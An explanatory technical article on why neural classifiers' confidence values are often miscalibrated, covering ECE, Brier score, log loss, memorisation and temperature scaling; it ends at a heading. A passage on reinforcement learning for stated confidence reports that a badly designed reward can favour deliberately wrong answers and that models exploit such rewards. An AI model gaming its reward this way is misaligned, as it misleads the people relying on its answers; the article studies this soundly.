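# Why calibrated classifier confidence is hard to learn from labelled data, and when it matters

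## What a confidence value is and when it is calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of several diagnoses for a photograph of a skin lesion. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. With each answer they usually output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the chance that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated when this reading is correct. The idea predates machine learning, and Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace it to meteorology, where forecasters had to explain what they meant by an 80% chance of rain.

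Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" with a confidence of 90%. If the classifier is calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with this confidence are right. This describes a group of answers, so only a reader who knows nothing else about the case can safely treat 90% as the probability that this particular answer is right.

### From raw scores to a confidence value

A neural network does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to 1:

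$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the answer, and that largest value is the confidence.

Take a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and toads, and suppose its logits for one picture are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2. Softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05, so the answer is "cat" with confidence 0.84. If all three logits were twice as large, the answer would still be "cat", but the confidence would be 0.98. The formula leaves the scale of the logits open, so it cannot by itself make the result match any real frequency. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call softmax values pseudo-probabilities for this reason. (Temperature scaling, a common correction, adjusts exactly this scale by dividing all logits by one number.)

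### What calibration requires

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. The classifier is overconfident at that value if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

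A single answer can neither meet nor break this condition. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that one answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 misses the outcome by 0.3 or by 0.7. But if seven out of ten answers given at 0.7 are right, the confidence matches the accuracy exactly. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, used to explain its forecasts to the public in the same way. In a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, it said that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but that over a long run of such days it should rain on about 80% of them.

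A confidence value can be calibrated for a group of answers but wrong for parts of that group. Suppose a classifier attaches 0.90 to 600 answers and 540 of them are right. Those 600 might consist of 300 easy questions, all answered correctly, and 300 harder ones with 240 correct answers. The value is then calibrated for the 600 together, but too low for the easy questions and too high for the harder ones. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a calibrated prediction as an average of the true probabilities over inputs that the model does not distinguish. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a disease-risk score, which can be calibrated over the whole population and still be inaccurate for patients with a particular medical history if there are too few of them to affect the overall figure much.

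Hu (2024) shows in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because the cases any other predictor gets wrong can be put into a group of their own. A patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, history and hospital, and each may suggest a different probability. Deciding which probability applies to the patient is known in philosophy as the reference class problem, and calibration within one chosen group does not settle it.

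According to Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, acting on calibrated probabilities as if they were the true ones is optimal on average, among all policies that depend only on the predictor's output. Hullman and colleagues examine what happens when the decision-maker has other information. Their example is a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions remotely from photographs with the help of a model's prediction. A calibrated value is a sound basis for the decision if the doctor has no relevant information beyond the model's. If the doctor has also talked to the patient, they may be able to tell apart cases that the model does not distinguish. The value is calibrated for those cases as a group, so following it can make the decision worse. People often involve an expert because they expect the expert to know things that aren't in the data, so Simeone's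 result applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to.

### Measuring it: two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right. A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. B gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 540 of those (90%) are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.85, and 260 of those (65%) are right.

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against confidence. Real classifiers rarely output the same value twice, so analysts first sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A's only point, (0.80, 0.80), is on the diagonal. B's points, (0.95, 0.90) and (0.85, 0.65), are below it, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers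 each point represents.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ answers in $M$ bins, with $n_m$ answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_m$ the average confidence. A has an ECE of 0. For B the sum is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, so on average its confidence is 11 percentage points off.

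The ECE depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration* that using few bins biases the estimate, while using many leaves some nearly empty and makes the estimate noisy. Opposite errors can cancel inside a wide bin. If B attached 0.85 to its better group and 0.725 to its worse one, it would be underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second. Ten bins would give an ECE of 0.06. With only two bins, both groups would fall into the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE would be 0.

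The Brier score needs no bins. It goes back to a paper on grading weather forecasts, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form used here it is the mean squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ of each answer and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Other versions of the score sum over all the classes, so their values are not comparable with these. For A, the 800 right answers contribute 0.2² each and the 200 wrong ones contribute 0.8² each, which averages to a score of 0.160. The same calculation for B's two groups gives 0.1625.

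So A scores better on both measures, but only B separates out 600 answers that are much more reliable than the rest. Replacing B's 0.95 with 0.90 and its 0.85 with 0.65 would change the comparison.

| Classifier | Confidence (share right) | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (80%) | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.95 (90%), 0.85 (65%) | 80% | 0.11 | 0.1625 |
| B, corrected | 0.90 (90%), 0.65 (65%) | 80% | 0 | 0.145 |

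### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Unlike A, B has discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, no better than chance, because all its values are equal. B scores 0.69. The correction doesn't change this score, because AUC depends only on the order of the values and 0.90 is still above 0.65. Accuracy is a separate property and is the same for all three rows of the table.

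Calibration also doesn't require any skill at the task. If a program is given ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time, its ECE is 0, as Pavlovic notes, even though it hasn't used the pictures.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability. Proper scoring rules can be split into parts, and in the version Lane gives, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the answers. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, and here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score is 0.16. B's score is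 0.0175 − 0.015 + 0.16 = 0.1625. The correction removes B's reliability term and keeps its resolution term, which lowers its score to 0.145.

Resolution can help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose a user accepts any answer with at least a 75% chance of being right and checks the others by hand. With A, this user accepts everything, including 200 errors. With the corrected B, the user checks 400 answers and catches 140 of the 200 errors. With the original B, both confidence values are above 0.75, so the user checks nothing and B's discrimination doesn't help. The benefit also depends on the user's threshold, since someone who accepts a 50% chance of being right would accept all 1,000 answers from either classifier. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) contains a formal proof that a calibrated predictor does not necessarily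 serve all decision makers equally well.

A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a confidence value is good. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, point out that anyone can reach an ECE near 0 by measuring a classifier's accuracy on a held-out set (labelled examples kept out of training) and attaching that number to every answer. This produces classifier A without changing the answers or the accuracy. They want researchers to report the Brier score or the log loss, another proper scoring rule, next to the ECE. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of correction methods, ranks them by improvement in Brier score and keeps the ECE as a diagnostic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) proposes replacing the ECE with the calibration part of a proper score, the reliability term, which needs no bins. That works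 for A and B, which reuse the same few values. But Lane observes that when every answer has its own value, the reliability term equals the whole score, so the values from most neural networks still need some grouping or smoothing. A would also have ranked above the uncorrected B on Brier score alone, even though one simple correction would have made B the better classifier.

All of this concerns only the top answer. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that this "confidence calibration" is a weaker requirement than calibration of the full list of class probabilities. Pavlovic illustrates the difference with two outputs for a self-driving car that give "no creature" the same top probability but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal". The two outputs count the same in the ECE, though perhaps a car should respond to them differently.

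### What counts as right: hard labels, soft labels and kinds of uncertainty

The measures above require knowing whether each answer was right. Usually this is judged against a hard label, which names one class and gives no probability. Suppose ten annotators look at a blurred picture, and seven say cat and three say dog. Common practice is to treat the majority label, "cat", as the truth, which amounts to the probabilities (1, 0, 0) for cat, dog and toad. A soft label would keep the annotator distribution, (0.7, 0.3, 0).

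The calibrated confidence depends on this choice. If a classifier answers "cat" on a hundred pictures of this kind, every answer is correct under the majority labels, so the calibrated confidence is 1, whereas it is 0.7 under the annotators' individual labels. Pavlovic describes a stricter notion, calibration to human uncertainty, in which the probability of each class must match the share of annotators who chose it for each picture, not just on average over a group. Checking this requires many annotations per picture, and datasets that have them are only gradually appearing.

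A confidence of 0.7 can also have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world or the labels, as when a picture is too blurred for anyone to be sure or the classes overlap. *JUCAL* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, typically because there were too few training examples, and it should shrink with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, but very unsure of an estimate of 20% because data are lacking.

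The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. A new measurement of each case, such as a sharper photograph, can reduce uncertainty that seemed inherent in the world. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that, conversely, some lack of knowledge remains however much more data is collected from the same source, and disappears only with data from elsewhere.

A confidence value does not distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to the predictor's lack of knowledge. Johnson and colleagues compare a predictor that outputs 50% heads because it knows a coin is fair with one that outputs 50% because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Both are calibrated, but only the first predicts as well as possible. Johnson and colleagues note that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate because the training data contain a sampled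 outcome for each input but not the underlying probability.

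## What theory says about learning probabilities from one label per example

Training data rarely contain the probability that a confidence value is meant to match. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, train networks to estimate, from a microscope image of a tumour, how likely the patient is to live another five years. Two patients with the same image can have different outcomes, because other illnesses also affect survival, so the right output for an image is a probability. But each patient's label records only whether they survived (1) or died (0), not the underlying probability, such as 0.7 or 0.4.

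A single label carries some information about the underlying probability. If patients of a certain kind survive with probability 0.7, their labels (1 for survival, 0 for death) average 0.7 in the long run, so statisticians call each label an unbiased draw. A classifier can learn the probability if its training in effect averages over many such labels, but not if it fits each label separately.

### Why log loss is lowest at the true probability

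Most neural classifiers learn by minimising log loss (also called cross-entropy), the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the class that occurred. Suppose the true probability of survival is $q$ and the classifier outputs $p$. With probability $q$ the loss is $-\ln p$, and otherwise it is $-\ln(1-p)$, so the expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

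The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the minimum is at $p = q$. For $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, 0.611 at $p = 0.7$, 0.765 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.389 at $p = 0.99$. Overstating the probability leads to a high expected loss because the loss for the 30% of patients who die is then so large.

*Confidence Falls Short* (2026) gives the expected log loss for any number of classes as $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. The first term is the entropy of the true distribution $q$, the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid (0.611 in the example). The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are equal. The Brier score splits in the same way, into $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Both are proper scoring rules, and neither requires anyone to know $q$, only that outcomes occur at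 that rate.

### How memorising labels pushes confidence to 0 and 1

The derivation uses the expected loss over all possible cases, but training lowers the average loss over a finite set of examples. Suppose ten patients each have a 0.7 chance of survival, and seven survive. A model that outputs 0.7 for all ten has an average training loss of 0.611. A network flexible enough to tell the ten patients' images apart can output 0.99 for the survivors and 0.01 for the others, which lowers the average training loss to 0.01.

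If the network gives 70% of new patients of the same kind 0.99 and the rest 0.01, with no relation to what happens to them, it is right 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.99, and its expected loss is 1.94. The network can fit each training label with near-certainty only because each image comes with one label. If every image appeared a hundred times, with a fresh outcome each time, the network would have to give all the copies the same output, and 0.7 would be the best choice.

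Training doesn't stop at 0.99 either. For an example whose right class is $y$, the log loss after the softmax is

$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, all the differences $z_y - z_j$ are positive. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every logit, and therefore every difference, which lowers the loss on every example. In the earlier example with logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.2 for cat, dog and toad, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.18 to 0.02 if the picture shows a cat. If it shows a dog, the loss rises from 2.2 to 4.0, but the training set has no such mistakes left to counteract the growth of the weights.

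Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear boundary divides without error. No finite weights minimise the log loss on such data. Under gradient descent, the standard training procedure, the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges to that of the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The direction determines which class the model picks and the length determines how confident it is, so the model's predictions can stabilise, or even improve, while its confidence keeps rising.

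Soudry and colleagues see the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Passes through the training data | Length of weight vector | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on held-out pictures as training went on, but its loss on them more than doubled because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the held-out loss eventually grows without limit if the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out example.

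According to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), growing weights explain extreme confidence but do not by themselves imply worse calibration. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time should be very confident. Calibration worsens when confidence rises faster than accuracy, which is most likely where the outcomes themselves are uncertain.

Liu and colleagues tested whether networks can learn probabilities from one label per example. They took photographs of faces with known ages, assigned each person a risk of an imaginary disease (in one version, age divided by 100), and used that risk to draw at random whether the person fell ill. The networks were trained on only the faces and outcomes, but the researchers knew the true risks. Training on log loss gave well-calibrated probabilities when the outcomes were redrawn from those risks before every pass through the data, but the outputs eventually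 collapsed to 0 or 1 when each face kept one fixed outcome. The faces and the loss were the same in both cases, so the fixed labels account for the collapse.

The network's probabilities collapse to 0 or 1 late in training. In the early passes through the data, it learns what many examples have in common, and its probabilities are reasonably calibrated. It fits individual outcomes only later. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The error of its estimates falls steadily at first, but if the ratio of features to training examples exceeds a threshold, further training drives every output to 0 or 1.

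Stopping training early therefore helps only partly. In the version where risk is age divided by 100, Liu and colleagues stopped a network at its lowest held-out loss, and its estimates had a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points relative to the true risks, compared with 11 for the network trained with redrawn outcomes. Their method starts from the early-stopped network and trains it alternately on the observed outcomes and on the outcome frequencies among examples with similar outputs. This reduced the error to 13 points. In another version, where most risks were near 0 or 1, the three approaches had much more similar errors.

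On real tasks, the method lowered the ECE from 0.12 to 0.09 for predicting cancer survival and from 0.11 to 0.05 for predicting whether rainfall would increase within the hour. The survival forecasts were still weak, with a Brier score of 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model gets by outputting 0.5 for every patient.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) finds that a classifier's calibration and its ability to separate cases usually peak at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss is a compromise between them. It proposes training only for separation and calibrating afterwards.

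### Overconfidence in a correct model with plenty of data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) show in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that using a smaller model and more data to prevent memorisation reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. They study logistic regression on data that come from a logistic model, so the classifier has exactly the right form. There are many more examples than weights, so the classifier can't memorise them. It is still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5.

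In their setting an input $x$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed features, and the label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $w$ is the true weight vector. Training on $n$ examples yields an estimate $\hat w$ at an angle $\theta$ to $w$. When the classifier outputs $p$, the actual probability of the label 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w\rVert \sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

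where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With perfect weights the angle is zero, the lengths agree, and the expression equals $p$.

With a finite sample, the classifier also fits chance patterns in the labels. These add components at right angles to $w$, which make the estimate too long and tilt it away from $w$. The first term inside the brackets then shrinks, so the true log-odds are less extreme than the classifier's. For outputs above 0.5, this puts the actual probability below the classifier's output. Because of the tilt, inputs with the same output also have different true probabilities, which the second term represents. Averaging over this spread lowers the actual probability further, because $\sigma$ flattens out above zero.

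The resulting overconfidence is roughly $C_p \cdot d/n$, where $C_p$ is a positive constant that depends on the output $p$ and on the length of $w$. If $w$ has length 1 and there are 20 examples per weight, then to a first approximation the estimated vector is 16% too long and tilted by about 25 degrees, and answers given with confidence 0.9 are right about 84% of the time. With 100 examples per weight, they are right almost 89% of the time. The effect is considerable for a model with hundreds of features and a few thousand examples, but negligible for one with ten features and a million examples.

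This bias doesn't appear in textbook statistical analyses because they usually hold the number of features fixed while the sample size $n$ grows. The errors then shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and are about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues let the numbers of features and examples grow together, which they consider more realistic. Their simulations, with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, closely match the theory.

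They also fitted a linear classifier to 25,000 real images from five CIFAR-10 classes, drew new labels from the fitted model's probabilities, and trained a second linear classifier on those labels. The second classifier was still overconfident, even though it had the same form as the model that generated its labels.

The result applies to training without a penalty on large weights (regularisation). Adding one generally reduces the error by shortening $\hat w$, although the penalty strength that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy. Overconfidence also depends on the output function. Bai and colleagues construct a different one for which the fitted model is underconfident, but only for outputs between about 0.50 and 0.51.

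### When minimising a proper loss is enough

Minimising a proper loss does give calibrated outputs in some circumstances, and Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, identify which. In their setting a predictor $f$ outputs the probability that a label $y$ is 1. They show that $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody can lower its expected loss just by relabelling its outputs, for instance by replacing every 0.9 with 0.8. For a loss $\ell$ whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability, the condition is

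$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every function } \kappa: [0,1] \to [0,1]$$

The proof has two parts. If $f$ is calibrated, a share $v$ of the cases with output $v$ have the label 1, so predicting $v$ for those cases minimizes a proper loss. If $f$ is not calibrated, replacing each output with the share of its cases that actually have the label 1 lowers the loss. Classifier B from the previous section fails the test because correcting its two confidence values lowered its Brier score.

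A predictor can thus be far from the best possible one and still be calibrated. It only has to leave no gain from relabelling. Real networks won't meet the condition exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They define the post-processing gap, pGap, as the most that a gentle relabelling could reduce the expected squared loss. "Gentle" means that the correction $\kappa(v) - v$ changes no faster than $v$ does. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, smCE, which avoids the bins of the ECE. It is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))]$ over all functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change equally gently. The two quantities bound each other:

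$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

If no adjustment that varies gradually with a classifier's predicted probabilities can reduce its squared loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustment is applied to the logits.

A model that is too rigid can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, each input is a single number. Half the cases have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Outputting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

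Deep networks are more flexible, since an extra layer or two can make any smooth adjustment to the predicted probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a well-trained network has probably already made the adjustments that would easily reduce its loss, although they call part of this reasoning speculative. The condition concerns the expected loss on new cases, while training minimises the loss on the training examples. Earlier image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted every label, so the two losses diverged. They are nearly the same for a model trained on a massive dataset, perhaps seeing each example only once. On this account, one label per example is compatible with good calibration if there are enough examples and the model doesn't overfit them.

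### The claim that right-or-wrong feedback cannot teach confidence

Nair and Sinaga (2025), in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*, come to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They consider a network that outputs an answer and a separate confidence, and learns the confidence from correctness labels, which record only whether each answer was right. They claim that no learning algorithm can make such confidence both calibrated and varied, which they define as an ECE below 0.1 and a standard deviation above 0.15. Their argument runs as follows:

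1. A correctness label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information.
2. If the true confidence has $k$ equally common levels, specifying the level takes $\log_2 k$ bits. For three or more levels this exceeds one bit, and no algorithm can recover the missing information.
3. A right answer pushes the confidence towards 1 in the same way whether its true chance of being right was 60% or 90%. With repeated training, the confidences of all right answers therefore converge to one value.
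4. Confidence that has collapsed to one value can't match several different true levels, so the network must give up either calibration or variety.

A single label provides at most one bit of information about how likely an answer is to be right, but the thousands of labels in a training set can together show how often each kind of answer is right, provided the model can recognise which answers belong together. Suppose a model gives 100 answers of a kind that is right 60% of the time and 100 of a kind that is right 90% of the time. The observed shares of correct answers will typically be within about 5 and 3 percentage points of the true rates, which is close enough to tell the two kinds apart.

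The collapse argument goes wrong by following only the right answers. Under squared loss, a right answer with confidence $c$ contributes a gradient of $2(c-1)$ and a wrong one contributes $2c$. If a share $q$ of similar answers is right, the average gradient is

$$q \cdot 2(c-1) + (1-q) \cdot 2c = 2(c - q)$$

which is zero at $c = q$. So the confidence settles at 0.6 for one kind of answer and 0.9 for the other. The wrong answers hold it there, and they are more common in the first kind. Nair and Sinaga themselves prove that the true probability minimises the Brier score. They go on to state that training nevertheless leads to one confidence for all right answers and another for all wrong ones, but a network could only produce that pattern if it already knew which answers were wrong. It can know this for examples it has memorised, and there the collapse is real. That is a consequence of fitting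 a finite dataset too closely and doesn't come from a shortage of information in the labels.

Their experiments don't prove that this is impossible either. None of the twelve combinations of training method and image dataset passed both tests. But one of the three datasets was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which their networks were over 99% accurate. A perfectly calibrated classifier with that accuracy has an average confidence above 0.99. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation then can't exceed 0.1, so the classifier would fail the test for variety. On a synthetic medical dataset, ordinary training with right-or-wrong labels passed both tests, with an ECE of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.202.

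Temperature scaling also passed on two of the image datasets. It fits its correction to ordinary hard labels from a held-out set, so those labels must contain the information needed for the correction. Nair and Sinaga nevertheless set this result aside because they consider a transformation applied after training to be different from learning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide a direct counterexample. They train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward steers it towards better ones. Their model states an answer and a confidence $c$, and its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between $c$ and that outcome. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is

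$$q - \bigl[(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)\bigr] = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $q$, the probability that the answer is right. It is then $q^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, training on correctness alone left an ECE of 0.37. Adding the confidence term to the reward reduced the ECE to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed, at 62% instead of 63%. The stated confidence still varied between answers and separated right ones from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69. Both kinds of training used only right-or-wrong feedback, but they differed in whether the reward depended on the stated confidence.

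A badly chosen reward can favour deliberately wrong answers. If log loss replaced the squared gap, an answer with an even chance of being right would get an average reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would get 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with bounded penalties. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends their analysis to schemes in which the reward for a right answer varies with the confidence, and finds that models exploit badly designed ones in practice. Good calibration on the training task also doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks. The ECE of Damani and colleagues' model averaged 0.21 on six other question sets.

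### What is easy, costly and impossible

Measuring how often answers with a given confidence are right is easy. If the true share of right answers is $q$, the share observed among $m$ held-out answers with the same confidence has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. For $q = 0.8$, this is 2 percentage points with 400 answers and 0.4 points with 10,000. The number of input features and the size of the network don't matter, as long as the held-out examples resemble the cases in which people will use the model.

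Such an average can still be wrong for parts of the group, as with the 600 answers at 0.90 in the previous section. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) proposes finding those parts automatically from predictions and outcomes, since they may not match any category people would think to check.

Estimating the probability for each individual input takes a lot of data and requires an assumption about how inputs relate to one another. A common assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities, which lets a method average the labels of neighbouring examples. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) reviews the standard result that the best achievable error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $\beta$ describes how smooth the probabilities are and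 $d$ is the number of features. With $\beta = 1$, a basic level of smoothness, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. An image has thousands of features, so a network can only do well if it finds a much simpler description of what matters in the image. In the logistic regression that Bai and colleagues study, overconfidence falls much faster, in proportion to $d/n$, but only because the model's assumption about the data is exactly right.

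Barber proves that individual probabilities cannot be certified without any such assumption. Suppose inputs never repeat exactly, and a method must give a range for the probability at a new input that is correct 90% of the time, whatever the data are like. The data might come from a population where every input has a probability of 0.5, or from one where every input has a fixed label, with 0s and 1s scattered so irregularly that no pattern connects them. Samples from the two look alike because each input shows only one label, so a valid range must allow for either possibility. In the first population, Barber's bound implies that a 90% range has an average width of at least 0.9, however many examples there are.

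This result does not apply to calibration, which only concerns averages over inputs that receive the same output. It also would not apply if each input had many independent outcomes, because averaging them would reveal the input's probability without any assumption about similar inputs. Repeated labelling is possible for pictures, which can go to as many annotators as the budget allows, but not for a patient's survival, which happens only once.

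## How far raw softmax outputs are from calibrated ones, and what it takes to correct them

Guo and colleagues drew attention to overconfident neural networks in 2017, when they measured calibration on six image datasets and four document datasets. One of the image datasets was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On it, LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049. A ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165, so its confidence was off by more than 16 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, lowered the ResNet's ECE to 0.013.

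| Data | Network | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
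| 20 News (articles by topic) | Averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| SST (film reviews, good or bad) | TreeLSTM | 0.066 | 0.018 |

Most of the raw softmax outputs had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10. The ECE was lower on the house numbers, but a low ECE is easy to reach there because the network misread only 2% of them. A classifier that is right 98% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 percentage points on average.

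Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one design choice at a time, though they did not claim to have shown causation. ECE rose when they made a network deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In one training run, the error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same pictures got worse. Soudry and colleagues explain this pattern for linear classifiers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes much of the variation between classifiers to habit, because developers watch the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise.

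### Newer architectures and shifted data

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks grew. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. The vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best calibrated, and their advantage remained after temperature scaling. Neither relies on convolutions, the sliding filters used in ResNets.

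Within most model families, larger models were more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE. The amount of data used for pretraining (initial training on a large, general dataset) made little difference to ECE. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and found ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. They concluded that architecture was probably a major influence on calibration.

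They also tested the models on shifted data, which differ from the training data. One test set contained ImageNet pictures with blur, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. Error rate and ECE generally rose with the damage, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean pictures but better calibrated on badly damaged ones. The model families ranked in roughly the same order on artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes and on photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

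### Current image and text classifiers
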